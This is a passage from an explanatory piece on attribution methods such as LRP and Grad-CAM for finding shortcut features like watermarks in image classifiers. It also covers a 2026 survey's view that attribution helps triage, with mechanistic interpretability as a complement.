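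Clark and colleagues use this case to criticise LRP. In their experiment, LRP marked watermarks just as readily when they did not predict the class, so the same map could have appeared for a harmless tag. That is a fair objection to treating the map as a diagnosis, but the discovery is still valid because the evidence for the shortcut came from erasing and pasting the tag. The map helped researchers choose which of thousands of details to test, much as Grad-CAM did with the faces of doctors and nurses.

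Missing a shortcut is worse than raising a false alarm, which can be checked by editing the image and running the network again. Methods that favour bright or sharp-edged structure are likely to miss shortcuts that are neither. For example, a slight colour cast over the whole photograph would not appear as a distinct region on the map.

### The standing of the methods in 2026

This division of labour fits the conclusion of Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey that attribution is useful for triage and debugging but not sufficient on its own. They note that a map shows which inputs influenced the output, but not how the network represented those inputs or combined them from layer to layer. To explain that, they turn to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts and intervenes on them to see what changes.

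Attribution and mechanistic analysis overlap. Researchers can apply attribution methods to hidden features as well as pixels, and deleting the inputs that a map marks is a causal test. Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic analysis as slow, resource-intensive and often incomplete, and see it as a complement to methods that need fewer resources.
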